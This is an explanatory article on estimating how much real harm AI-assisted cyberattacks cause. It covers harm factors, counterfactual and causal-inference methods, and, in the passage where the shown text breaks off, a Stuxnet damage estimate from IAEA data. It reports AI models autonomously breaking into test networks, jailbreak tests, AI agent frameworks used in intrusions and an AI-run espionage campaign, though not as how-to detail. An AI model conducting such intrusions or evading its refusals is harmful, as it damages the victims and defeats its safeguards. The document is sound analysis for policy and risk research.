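# Measuring the real harm done by AI-assisted cyberattacks

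## The steps between an AI capability and a real loss

An AI-assisted cyberattack is an attack on computers, or on the people who use them, in which the attacker gives part of the work to an AI system. That part can range from correcting the grammar of a fraudulent email to carrying out most of the intrusion. Measuring the harm from these attacks means estimating how much damage victims have suffered and how much of it happened because the attackers had AI. Researchers have good evidence about what AI systems can do in tests, but the evidence about losses is thinner and comes from police complaints, insurance claims, payment records and the firms that clean up after break-ins.

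In November 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, ran OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra against Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The builders had planted no way in, but the model compromised the network without human help (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). It succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of model usage (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Because the network was simulated, nobody lost anything. Real victims of ransomware (malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays) paid criminals about $820 million in 2025, according to a count by the blockchain research company Chainalysis in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.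 That total doesn't show whether AI helped criminals obtain any of the money.

The test result concerns capability, which is what an AI system can do in a test, whether or not attackers use it. The $820 million is realized harm, which is the damage victims have suffered in money, lost service, stolen data or broken equipment. The steps between capability and realized harm are adoption by attackers, attempts, successful intrusions, damage and recovery, and the process can stop at any of them.

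### Where the chain can break

A test network is usually an easier target than a working company. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), covers an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. It reports that AISI's test ranges at the time lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms. The Zero Energy range has stronger security controls, though AISI ran its tests with the models' own safeguards switched off. Testers also don't share one standard for a well-defended target. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs that finished, but *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the outside security-testing firm Irregular, records no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

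An attacker must then get hold of the capability. AI companies try to prevent this by training models to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company's refusals and account checks do little against someone who downloads another model and runs it privately. In tests by the US standards agency NIST, Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, completed one of ten attempts at "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a small and weakly defended company. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish that simulation, had completed it in three of ten attempts in April.

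Attackers need a motive as well as the ability to attack. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study of malicious programs that spread by themselves, divides the risk into what attackers are able to do, what they are willing to do and the damage that follows. A criminal who could release a worm may see no way to profit from it. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rates a fundamental change in hostile actors' goals as unlikely and a gain in their speed, scale and efficiency as highly likely, which suggests that AI mostly helps people who already wanted to attack.

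Besides ransomware, attackers use a few other common methods. Phishing means sending messages that appear to come from a trusted sender, to get the reader to hand over a password or open a harmful file. In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates a work email account to redirect payments. A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its makers did not intend, and an exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. One attack often combines several of these methods. Among cases handled by the security consultancy S-RM, phishing for passwords accounted for 80 percent of business email compromises, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026).

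Attackers' time used to limit how many attacks they could attempt, and AI loosens that limit. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the NCSC described attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which AI agents carry out an intrusion. The frameworks search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale, but they are noisy, so defenders can spot them easily. The agency had not seen them exploit any new kind of weakness, and it thought standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. A patch, the software maker's repair, makes an exploit useless on every machine whose owner installs it.

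Most intrusions have several stages, and failure at any one of them can stop the attack. Suppose an attack has ten stages and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of passing each, independently of the others. The attack then succeeds about 35 percent of the time. Now suppose one stage is so well guarded that attackers pass it only 5 percent of the time. Even if AI guarantees success at the other nine, the attack still fails 95 percent of the time.

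An intruder still has to turn access into money. Stolen data needs a buyer, a diverted payment has to clear before anyone notices, and a ransom demand needs a victim who will pay. Chainalysis put the share of ransomware victims who paid in 2025 at 28 percent, a record low. Backups also limit losses, and 69 percent of victims in the consultancy S-RM's cases could mostly restore their systems. But backups can't undo data theft, which DLA Piper notes has become the main means of extortion. The share of victims who paid in S-RM's cases rose from 14 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2025. This doesn't contradict Chainalysis's record low, because S-RM counts only its own cases and Chainalysis covers the whole industry.

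### Harm as a product of four factors

Analysts can write the chain as an accounting identity:

harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × average loss per success

A success here is an attack that gets far enough to do damage, and the loss is the damage that remains after the victim recovers. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use the same four factors for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and multiply them to get expected economic damage per year. Capability is not one of the factors, so a more capable model changes harm only by changing at least one of them. This is why Murray and colleagues call capability assessments an imperfect proxy for risk. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a summary of the same approach, explains that the number of attackers and the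 attempts per attacker are separate factors because an analyst wants to know whether AI brings in new criminals or lets existing ones attack more often.

Because the factors multiply, falls in some can offset a large rise in another. If 1,000 attackers each make 50 attempts a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $20,000, the yearly harm is $10 million. Suppose AI then lets each attacker make 150 attempts a year. Defenders filter out more of these hurried attacks, so the success rate drops to 0.4 percent, and better backups reduce the average loss to $17,000. The yearly harm is now $10.2 million, only 2 percent higher, although the number of attempts has tripled.

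Claimed ransomware attacks grew by 50 percent in 2025, while Chainalysis's total for ransom payments fell by 8 percent, from $892 million to $820 million (Infosecurity Magazine, *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*). Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to rise to about $900 million as it traces more payments, just as the 2024 total rose from an initial $813 million, which would leave payments flat. On either figure, the average payment per claimed attack dropped by a third or more. The median payment, among victims who paid, rose from $12,738 to $59,556. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* attributes the small net change in the total to fewer victims paying and larger payments from those who did. Someone who saw only the attack count would have inferred a steep rise in harm. However, ransoms are only part of the damage. Victims who refuse to pay still bear the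 costs of the outage and rebuilding, which may well have grown with the number of attacks.

The identity is true by definition, but it is misleading to treat its factors as independent. If AI draws in unskilled newcomers, the number of attackers rises and the average success rate probably falls, because newcomers fail more often. The average loss can also depend heavily on a few very large cases. A reader commenting on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* objected that multiplying such numbers teaches us little, and that asking experts directly about the outcome would be more informative. That objection is strong for forecasts, where all four numbers may be guesses. For losses that have already happened, the identity is a way to organize the data and see which number is missing.

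### Losses that involve AI and losses that AI caused

AI-touched loss is the whole loss from attacks in which AI played any part, including loss that would have happened anyway. If every fraudster used a chatbot to check spelling, AI-touched loss would equal the entire loss from online fraud, yet victims might be no worse off than before. Counts of AI-assisted attacks have the same problem. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by AI-enabled adversaries rose 89 percent from 2024 to 2025, and adds that most of them relied on existing methods. Such a count can rise because attackers attack more often or because more of them use AI. CSIS also attributes about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency losses in 2025 to North Korean operations, whose members used AI to fake identities and get through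 job interviews. All of that would count as AI-touched loss. Estimating how much of it AI caused requires a comparison with what the operators would have taken without AI.

Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's results that comes from having AI, compared with the other tools available. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the performance of people working with AI divided by that of people working with ordinary tools such as search engines. A ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with AI. Researchers measure uplift in trials with human subjects, so the ratio reflects ability at a task. Fivefold uplift at writing phishing emails multiplies harm by five only if writing was what limited the attackers.

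Fraud and extortion leave a payment to count. After espionage, the owner still has the original data, and the harm depends on what a foreign government does with its copy, perhaps years later. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, probably run by a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which an AI agent did most of the work, including taking the data out. CSIS treats it as one of the first confirmed cases of its kind, yet it might not appear at all in a table of financial losses. Sabotage produces a repair bill, but saboteurs usually want something larger, such as a halted factory or a delayed weapons programme, and the bill is little evidence of whether they achieved it. Murray and colleagues convert all nine of their scenarios into dollars for consistency, while noting that attacks can also do psychological and physical harm and even kill people. The conversion makes different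 kinds of harm comparable, but it relies on a judgement about value that can't be checked against an invoice. Counts of broken machines or hours without service are often more reliable.

### Why insurers, regulators and AI companies need different numbers

A cyber insurer pays for a covered loss whether or not the attacker used AI, so it cares about total losses. AI matters to the insurer mainly because it may make past claims a poor guide to future losses. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* warns that past claims are already a poor guide, because attack tools change quickly and the record is sparse, in some cases because someone has deliberately hidden the data. A regulator considering restricting a model needs to know only how much harm the restriction would prevent, which excludes any harm attackers would have done with other tools.

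AI companies need such estimates to decide when a model calls for stronger safeguards, and their thresholds differ. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. This definition does not include losses, whereas Google's threshold, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares with OpenAI's, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". A test such as Zero Energy can go a long way towards showing whether a model has crossed OpenAI's threshold, but applying Google's also requires estimates of who would attack, how often and at what cost. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses cyber-range results as the best public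 proxy for capability, but cautions that they do not directly estimate how often real crimes succeed.

### Two opposite worries

Some analysts fear that announcements about capability exaggerate the danger. In spring 2026, CSIS called fears of AI-driven attacks understandable but misplaced, and warned that defenders might prepare for exotic threats while neglecting ordinary ones. CSIS noted that the Russian group Fancy Bear had built an AI model into its malware LAMEHUG, but CrowdStrike saw no meaningful gain in effectiveness. CSIS also pointed to two strains of ransomware, written with AI help, that shared the same encryption flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a related complaint, that Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview as exceptionally dangerous when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. Test results since then have made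 CSIS's description of autonomous attacks as "largely aspirational" outdated, at least as a statement about capability, but its point about harm still holds because it concerns what attackers had gained in practice.

Others fear that proof of harm will come too late to be useful. A few weeks after Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute tested a newer version that finished it in six attempts out of ten, and by November models were breaking into a far better defended network. Loss figures for a single year are still changing long after the year ends, as the ransomware totals show. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that slow human trials could also leave policymakers "legislating yesterday's threat landscape". Tests can also underestimate what models can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites models from which outsiders reportedly drew more cyber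 capability than tests before release had found. Proof may also take a long time because, the report adds, incident reports rarely allow analysts to say with confidence that AI, rather than something unrelated, is behind a trend.

Both sides can cite events in Britain in the autumn of 2026. On 22 September Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. On 3 November the head of the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, although experts had still not seen a matching increase in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said it had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Those who worry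 about delay can point out that the rise had been under way for weeks before the agency announced it. Sceptics can answer that the number of AI-assisted attacks grows when existing attackers start using AI, and that the NCSC gave no figure for the losses.

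## Estimating what would have happened without AI

Counterfactual harm is realized harm minus the harm that would have occurred without the AI tool in question:

counterfactual harm = H(with AI) − H(without AI)

Police, insurers and incident responders can observe at least part of the harm done by attackers who used AI, but nobody can observe the harm those attackers would have done without it. Doctors face the same difficulty when they ask whether a drug cured a patient, because they can't see how that patient would have fared without the drug. In *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (2005), Höfler treats this as a problem of missing data. Researchers have to estimate the missing outcome from other people, places or times, and their methods differ mainly in which of these they use.

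Subtracting an estimate of worldwide damage without AI from the worldwide total with AI is rarely useful. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adopts an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime damage without AI, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Given that uncertainty, even an increase as large as $50 billion a year would be too small to detect. Analysts therefore do better to estimate the difference directly, for one kind of attack or one group of attackers.

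### One crew, with and without AI

Without AI, a hypothetical criminal group attempts 1,000 attacks a year, 2 percent of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The 20 successful attacks cost victims $1.0 million in total. With AI, the group attempts 3,000 attacks and 2.2 percent succeed, but it also robs smaller firms, so the average loss falls to $35,000. The 66 successful attacks cost victims $2.31 million in total.

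The AI-touched loss is the full $2.31 million, since the crew used AI throughout. The counterfactual harm is $1.31 million, so the attributable share is 57 percent of that loss.

These figures assume that no one else would have attacked the crew's extra victims. Suppose instead that other criminals would have inflicted a third of the added loss on the same firms. This displacement lowers the counterfactual harm to about $0.87 million and the attributable share to 38 percent.

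The result also depends on what the analyst counts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses "volume uplift", which compares the number of attacks with and without AI. This crew's volume uplift would be threefold, although its losses only slightly more than doubled. Similarly, the share attributable to AI is 70 percent of successes (46 of 66) but 57 percent of losses.

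Among real criminals the share may be much lower than in this example. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that AI was mostly replacing older ways of pasting code, checking for errors and looking up commands, largely for people who already had the skills. Beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts than out of AI. Losses from such attacks would involve AI, but most would have occurred without it. The exceptions were in areas that criminals had already automated heavily, such as social media bots, fraudulent search results and some romance scams. Forum posts are weak evidence about states and organised crime groups, which the study set aside. The paper also appeared in March 2026, before the release of the models that now break into defended test networks.

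### Choosing the "without"

"Without AI" can mean several things. In Höfler's example, a trial that tests a drug against a placebo measures a different effect from one that tests it against an existing drug, and neither trial is wrong. The table applies the same idea to the crew, using invented figures throughout. The crew's loss with AI is $2.31 million in every row.

| Comparison | Loss in that world | Counterfactual harm | Attributable share |
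|---|---|---|---|
| The crew has no AI, but defenders keep theirs | $1.00m | $1.31m | 57% |
| The crew has older models but no frontier model | $1.68m | $0.63m | 27% |
| The crew loses one company's model and switches to another | $1.93m | $0.38m | 16% |
| Neither the crew nor the defenders have AI | $1.30m | $1.01m | 44% |

Someone who wants to know how much AI has added to crime needs the comparison in the first or last row, while a regulator deciding whether to restrict a single company's model needs the one in the third. Published safety frameworks don't always specify which comparison they use. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Google's 2025 framework measures added cyber harm against a world "without generative AI", while OpenAI's 2025 "High" and "Critical" levels specify no comparison.

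The choice of comparison became a public argument over open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Critics pointed to dangerous things that such models could do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, answered that the relevant quantity was marginal risk, the extra risk to society compared with closed models or with existing technology such as web search. A model that repeats what anyone can read on Wikipedia adds little. They asked analysts to:

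1. identify the threat and the people behind it;
2. describe the risk that already exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. give evidence of the added risk;
5. consider how easily defenders could adapt;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Six of the seven misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues assessed left the analysis incomplete. They concluded in February 2024 that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. That conclusion can't be relied on for current models, but the reasoning behind it is still sound. It is also a reason not to be complacent about closed models, since they warned that any comparison with a closed model has to examine how well its safeguards work.

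Assessing marginal risk one model at a time can understate the total harm from AI. Suppose the crew can switch freely between two equally good models. Removing either one prevents no harm, because the crew turns to the other, but removing both prevents $1.31 million in losses. Each company could correctly report that its own model adds no harm. A similar problem arises over time if every new model's baseline includes its predecessors. Five releases that each raise losses by 10 percent over the last would look minor individually, but together they would raise losses by 61 percent. A one-model comparison is therefore suitable for a decision about that model, but an estimate of the total needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools criminals had in 2022.

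The baseline also has to include ordinary tools. Vaccaro and colleagues give the unaided group in their proposed trials access to search engines and documentation, so that the comparison does not understate what people can do without AI. If that group still can't do the task at all, the uplift ratio divides by zero and becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning sign of a new capability. Counterfactual harm stays finite because it is a difference. For example, a crew that could steal nothing without AI and steals $2.31 million with it has caused $2.31 million of counterfactual harm.

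### Before-and-after comparisons

The simplest way to estimate the harm that would have occurred without AI is to fit a line to the data from before AI arrived and extend it past that date. Researchers then compare the line with what happened, a method statisticians call interrupted time series analysis. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without AI, and it fails when something else changes at about the same time.

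Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, applied the method to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Their equation was

Y = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × (after release) + β₃ × (time since release) + error

Y is the number of reports in a week, β₂ is the sudden jump at the release and β₃ is the change in slope afterwards. One dataset held about 464 million reports of internet addresses involved in malicious activity. Weekly reports jumped by 1.12 million, to roughly a quarter above the earlier trend. The other dataset held 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams, and weekly reports jumped by about 722, or roughly three-quarters. Luu and Samuel reran the scam analysis with a model that accounted for links between neighbouring weeks and for the price of Bitcoin. The jump remained, but the continued rise after it was no longer statistically significant.

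The jumps are real features of the data, but they are weak evidence that AI caused them. Criminals would have needed time to learn a new tool, so the counts would probably have risen gradually, and a sudden jump is some reason to suspect another cause. The counts also measure reports rather than losses, and they depend on how many people use the reporting sites. Luu and Samuel had no comparison series unaffected by AI, and they urge caution about causality.

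Later AI releases suit the method even less. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, a standard tutorial, recommends it for changes introduced over a clearly defined period, such as a new vaccine programme, but AI companies release models every few weeks and attackers adopt them at different speeds. A checklist from the medical-evidence network Cochrane, reproduced in *Effectiveness of brief interventions*, covers whether the change was independent of other changes and whether it could have affected data collection. AI affects data collection if defenders use it to detect attacks they would previously have missed, because recorded attacks then rise even when real ones don't. Both questions apply to the dispute over whether AI caused the rise in breaches in October 2026.

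### Comparing attacks that AI helps more and less

A comparison group can deal with some of these problems. *Are We in Control?*, a simulation study of such designs, calls the control series a "real-world" counterfactual, as opposed to one extended from an old trend. The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in the treated group.

Suppose AI helps greatly with email fraud but hardly at all with card skimming, in which thieves attach a reader to a cash machine. Over two years, losses from email fraud rise by $80 million, from $100 million to $180 million, while losses from skimming rise by $10 million, from $50 million to $60 million. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two increases, $70 million. Subtracting one increase from the other removes the effect of anything that raised both losses by the same amount,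 such as a recession or a change in policing.

*MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. The first is parallel trends, meaning that without AI the two kinds of loss would have changed by the same amount on average. This assumption depends on the scale used to measure losses, as the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) points out. If both kinds of loss would have grown by the same percentage instead of the same number of dollars, email fraud losses would have reached $120 million without AI, and the estimated effect would be $60 million. Past data can help an analyst choose between the two versions, but can't show which would have held in the later period without AI.

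Parallel trends are also doubtful because attackers choose where to use AI. They may adopt it first in the kinds of fraud that are already growing fastest, and the method would then attribute to AI growth that would have happened anyway. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, show that an analyst must trade off assumptions about how people select into treatment against assumptions about how outcomes would have changed over time. An analyst studying cybercrime therefore has to explain why particular criminals took up AI when they did.

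The second assumption is that nobody reacts in advance. Banks that tighten their payment checks before an expected model release would violate it. The third is that the treatment doesn't affect the comparison group. This assumption is especially likely to fail because criminals can switch from one type of crime to another. Suppose that AI persuades some skimmers to move into email fraud, shifting $5 million of losses from skimming to email fraud. Without AI, skimming losses would have reached $65 million and email fraud losses $115 million, a total of $180 million. The actual total is $240 million, so AI added $60 million. The estimate of $70 million is too high by $10 million, twice the amount that moved, because the move raises losses in one group and lowers them in the other. If AI also makes skimming easier, the estimate is too low.

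Methods for correcting spillovers require knowing who was exposed. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) shows that even when trends are parallel, comparison designs can fail if analysts don't know each group's level of exposure. For most attacks today, analysts don't know whether the attacker used AI.

#### Building an artificial comparison

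When no single group makes a good comparison, the synthetic control method builds one from several. *Splash! Robustifying Donor Pools for Policy Studies* (2023) explains that a weighted average of selected untreated units, called donors, can be a better comparison than a plain average of all untreated units. The researcher chooses weights so that the combination closely matches the treated unit before the change, then estimates the effect from the gap between the two afterwards.

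The method might suit a country whose language few foreign criminals speak. Hughes and colleagues note that shared language strongly shapes cybercrime markets and that better translation could give criminals access to new victims. An analyst could combine fraud figures from several English-speaking countries to match the country's own figures before AI, then check whether its fraud later rose above the combined figures. But AI reached the English-speaking countries too. If it raised fraud by 10 percent there and by 40 percent in the country under study, the estimated effect would be only about 30 percentage points.

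Spillovers can affect the donor pool even in textbook cases. Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, re-examined a classic study of California's tobacco control programme and found evidence of spillovers to other states. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) gives a procedure for detecting and excluding affected donors, and limits the error if it excludes the wrong ones. The method in *A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference* (2024) tolerates contaminated donors if the contamination is sparse. Neither method helps much if AI has affected every country in the pool.

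#### Using the amount of AI instead

When everyone uses AI to some extent, researchers can compare heavy users with light users. If harm rises steadily with AI use, that supports a causal reading, just as lung cancer deaths rising with the number of cigarettes smoked supported the case against smoking. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) gives the example of an American minimum-wage rise that applied in every state. No state could serve as an untreated group, so David Card compared states by the share of teenagers whose wages were below the new minimum.

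Callaway and colleagues show that comparing heavy and light users of AI requires "strong" parallel trends, which means that light users must be a fair guide to how heavy users would have fared with only a little AI. Suppose heavy users' takings grow by 40 percent and light users' by 10 percent. If the heavy users are more skilled criminals, whose takings would have grown by 20 percent with light use, then the extra AI accounts for only 20 of the 30 points between the groups. The other 10 come from the heavy users' greater skill. The usual check, comparing the groups' trends before they had AI, can't detect this problem because it arises only once people have the tool. Comparing levels of use also doesn't give the total effect of AI unless the analyst assumes what would have happened without it.

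### "But for" reasoning about a single attack

Victims and courts often want to know whether a particular attack would have happened without the AI. The relevant quantity is the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both occurred. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025) study this probability in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*.

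If the crew in the earlier example targets the same 1,000 firms with or without AI and hits no firm twice, AI raises a firm's risk of being hit from 2 percent to 6.6 percent. The attributable fraction, a standard measure in epidemiology, is one minus the ratio of the lower risk to the higher, or about 70 percent. This equals the probability of necessity if two conditions hold. First, the two situations must differ only in whether the crew uses AI. Second, the crew must hit every firm with AI that it would have hit without it, a condition statisticians call monotonicity.

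Monotonicity fails if AI changes which targets the crew chooses. In the extreme case, the 20 firms it would have hit without AI all escape, and the 66 victims are all firms it would otherwise have left alone. AI was then necessary for all 66 losses, so the probability of necessity is 100 percent, even though the number of victims rose by only 46. The risk figures are the same in this case as when monotonicity holds, so the probability could be anywhere from 70 to 100 percent.

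Some American courts have used a rule based on this reasoning. In 2004, in litigation over silicone breast implants, a federal court in California required evidence that the implants had at least doubled the risk of a plaintiff's illness before it would accept that they had caused it. Without confounding, a doubled risk means that the exposure was more likely than not necessary. The crew's AI, which multiplies the risk by 3.3, would meet this standard. Failing to meet it doesn't show that an exposure was probably unnecessary, because the probability of necessity can exceed 50 percent even when the overall risk has less than doubled.

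An attack can also have several necessary causes. If a thief needed both an AI-written email and a company that had skipped a second password check, removing either would have prevented the whole loss, so each has an attributable share of 100 percent. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes researchers who took a fraction of about 25 percent for the main known risk factors for breast cancer to mean that the other 75 percent remained unexplained. That kind of subtraction doesn't work here, so a 57 percent share for AI doesn't limit the combined share of bad passwords, unpatched software and all other causes to 43 percent.

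### Bounds when data are missing

When the evidence can't support a single number, analysts can report the lowest and highest values consistent with it. Suppose investigators know only that a crew took $2.31 million with AI. If they assume that AI did not reduce the crew's takings, the counterfactual harm is between zero and $2.31 million. If old bank records show that similar crews used to take between $0.8 million and $1.2 million a year, the range narrows to between $1.11 million and $1.51 million. If other criminals might have inflicted up to half of the added loss anyway, the range widens to between about $0.56 million and $1.51 million, or 24 to 65 percent of the $2.31 million.

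A range that wide is still useful because it shows which fact is most worth finding out, in this case the amount of displacement. Each step relies on an assumption that a critic can challenge, and the method fails if any of them is wrong. For example, if the old bank records came from an unusually poor year for the crew, the true figure could fall outside the range.

Bounds for individual cases can be wider still. *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (2023) notes that, with observational data alone, the bounds on the probability of necessity run from 0 to 1. Narrowing them requires an experiment or a further assumption. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) extends the method from yes-or-no outcomes to amounts, which could include money lost. It finds that an exact answer is generally impossible but that weak assumptions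 can help considerably. One such assumption is that people with high outcomes under one condition also tend to have high outcomes under the other. For cyberattacks, this would mean that the firms that lose the most to AI-assisted criminals would also have lost the most to ordinary ones, which is plausible for large firms with poor security.

### Displacement, delay and defence

A study that follows one crew will miss displacement, because the crew's records don't show the losses that other criminals would have caused. Displacement is automatically included in a study of all losses in a country, since an attack that merely replaces another leaves the total unchanged. For the invented crew, the first kind of study would find $1.31 million and the second, if it could detect so small a change, $0.87 million. Police data on total losses are therefore useful even when they contain nothing about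 AI.

Attackers who lose one tool may switch to another. The best evidence comes from police action against booters, websites that flood a target with traffic for a fee. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that after the FBI seized 15 booters in December 2018, one was running again at a new web address, where the researchers' old login still worked. Its operator had registered the address that June and kept it in reserve. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) concludes that earlier crackdowns cut booter activity considerably, but often only briefly, as customers moved to other services. AI models are harder to replace than booters, though a criminal who already has a downloadable model can keep using it. An estimate of what restricting an AI model would prevent should allow for switching, and for the possibility that it takes months.

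Without AI, some attackers would have struck later rather than not at all. Epidemiologists distinguish an etiologic case, in which the exposure caused the disease when it occurred, from an excess case, in which the disease would not otherwise have occurred by the end of the study (*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* gives the full definitions). If AI lets a crew rob a firm in March that it would otherwise have robbed in November, AI caused the March robbery but did not change the annual total. *Causal models in epidemiology* explains that standard formulas miss cases that an exposure only brings forward, and so underestimate, by an unknown amount, the share of cases it helped cause.

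How much it matters that AI brought an attack forward depends on the kind of harm. A theft that happens eight months early costs the firm roughly the interest on the money, unless the firm would have fixed the flaw in the meantime, in which case it loses the full amount. The purpose of sabotage may be to gain time, as in the dispute over whether Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, delayed Iran's nuclear programme. An analyst should therefore state the period an estimate covers, because a one-year study will count an attack brought forward from the following year as entirely new, whereas a two-year study will not.

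Defenders use AI too, so the effect of attackers' AI depends on the defences they face. In the table above, the crew without AI takes $1.0 million from defenders who have AI and $1.3 million from defenders who don't. If the crew with AI would take $2.31 million and $3.47 million respectively, attackers' AI would add $1.31 million to losses when defenders have AI and $2.17 million when they don't. Defenders' AI would prevent $1.16 million of loss from the crew with AI. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) examines the effects of AI on each step of attack and of defence.

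An average can hide who gains and who loses. Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example that could describe two equally common kinds of firm. When AI is in general use, the risk of a loss rises from 10 to 40 percent for the first kind and falls from 80 to 10 percent for the second. The overall risk falls from 45 to 25 percent, so AI prevents more losses than it causes. Yet at least 60 percent of the firms that suffer a loss when AI is in use would not have suffered it without AI.

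The same issue affects policy. If a regulator could take a model away from criminals alone, the invented crew's victims would save $1.31 million. They would save $1.01 million if the restriction also took AI away from the defenders.

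## Using nuclear inspection data to estimate Stuxnet's damage

Stuxnet was a computer worm built to break centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It involved no AI, but it is relevant here because outside inspectors were already counting the centrifuges when the attack came, so analysts could estimate the damage without relying on the attacker or the victim. A security firm in Belarus found the worm in June 2010 while working on computers in Iran that kept crashing. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes how it reprogrammed the industrial controllers that ran such equipment and hid the changes from the operators. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the form of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. Iran used a basic model, the IR-1, which often broke in normal use, and its engineers piped the machines together in groups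 of 164 called cascades.

### What the inspectors recorded

The inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Their task was to check that Iran was not diverting uranium to undeclared uses, and the centrifuge counts were a by-product. The agency reported to its board about every three months. A typical report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), dated 16 November, gives the number of centrifuges installed, the number enriching uranium and the state of each group of cascades as of a single day two weeks earlier.

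The inspectors also tracked the uranium. They used calibrated equipment to weigh the gas going into and coming out of the cascades, and they took a full inventory about once a year. The November 2009 inventory showed that the plant had taken in 21,140 kg of uranium gas since February 2007 and had produced 1,808 kg of low-enriched gas, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (18 February 2010). Inspectors had also made 35 unannounced visits in three years, in addition to the regular ones. Seals and cameras monitored the plant between inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Increased Safeguards at Natanz* explains that the cameras were meant to catch unauthorised movements of nuclear material, but could also show workers changing the connections between centrifuges.

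Iran had built three units, first A24, then A26, then A28, each with up to 18 cascades. The table gives the counts for the whole plant and for A26, where most of the trouble occurred. Cascades "under vacuum" hold no uranium, though their centrifuges are usually spinning.

| Date of count | Centrifuges installed | Centrifuges enriching | A26 cascades enriching | A26 cascades under vacuum | A26 cascades not under vacuum |
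|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Feb 2009 | 5,537 | 3,936 | 6 | – | – |
| 31 May 2009 | 7,221 | 4,920 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 Aug 2009 | about 8,300 | 4,592 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 Nov 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 29–31 Jan 2010 | 8,610 | 3,772 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
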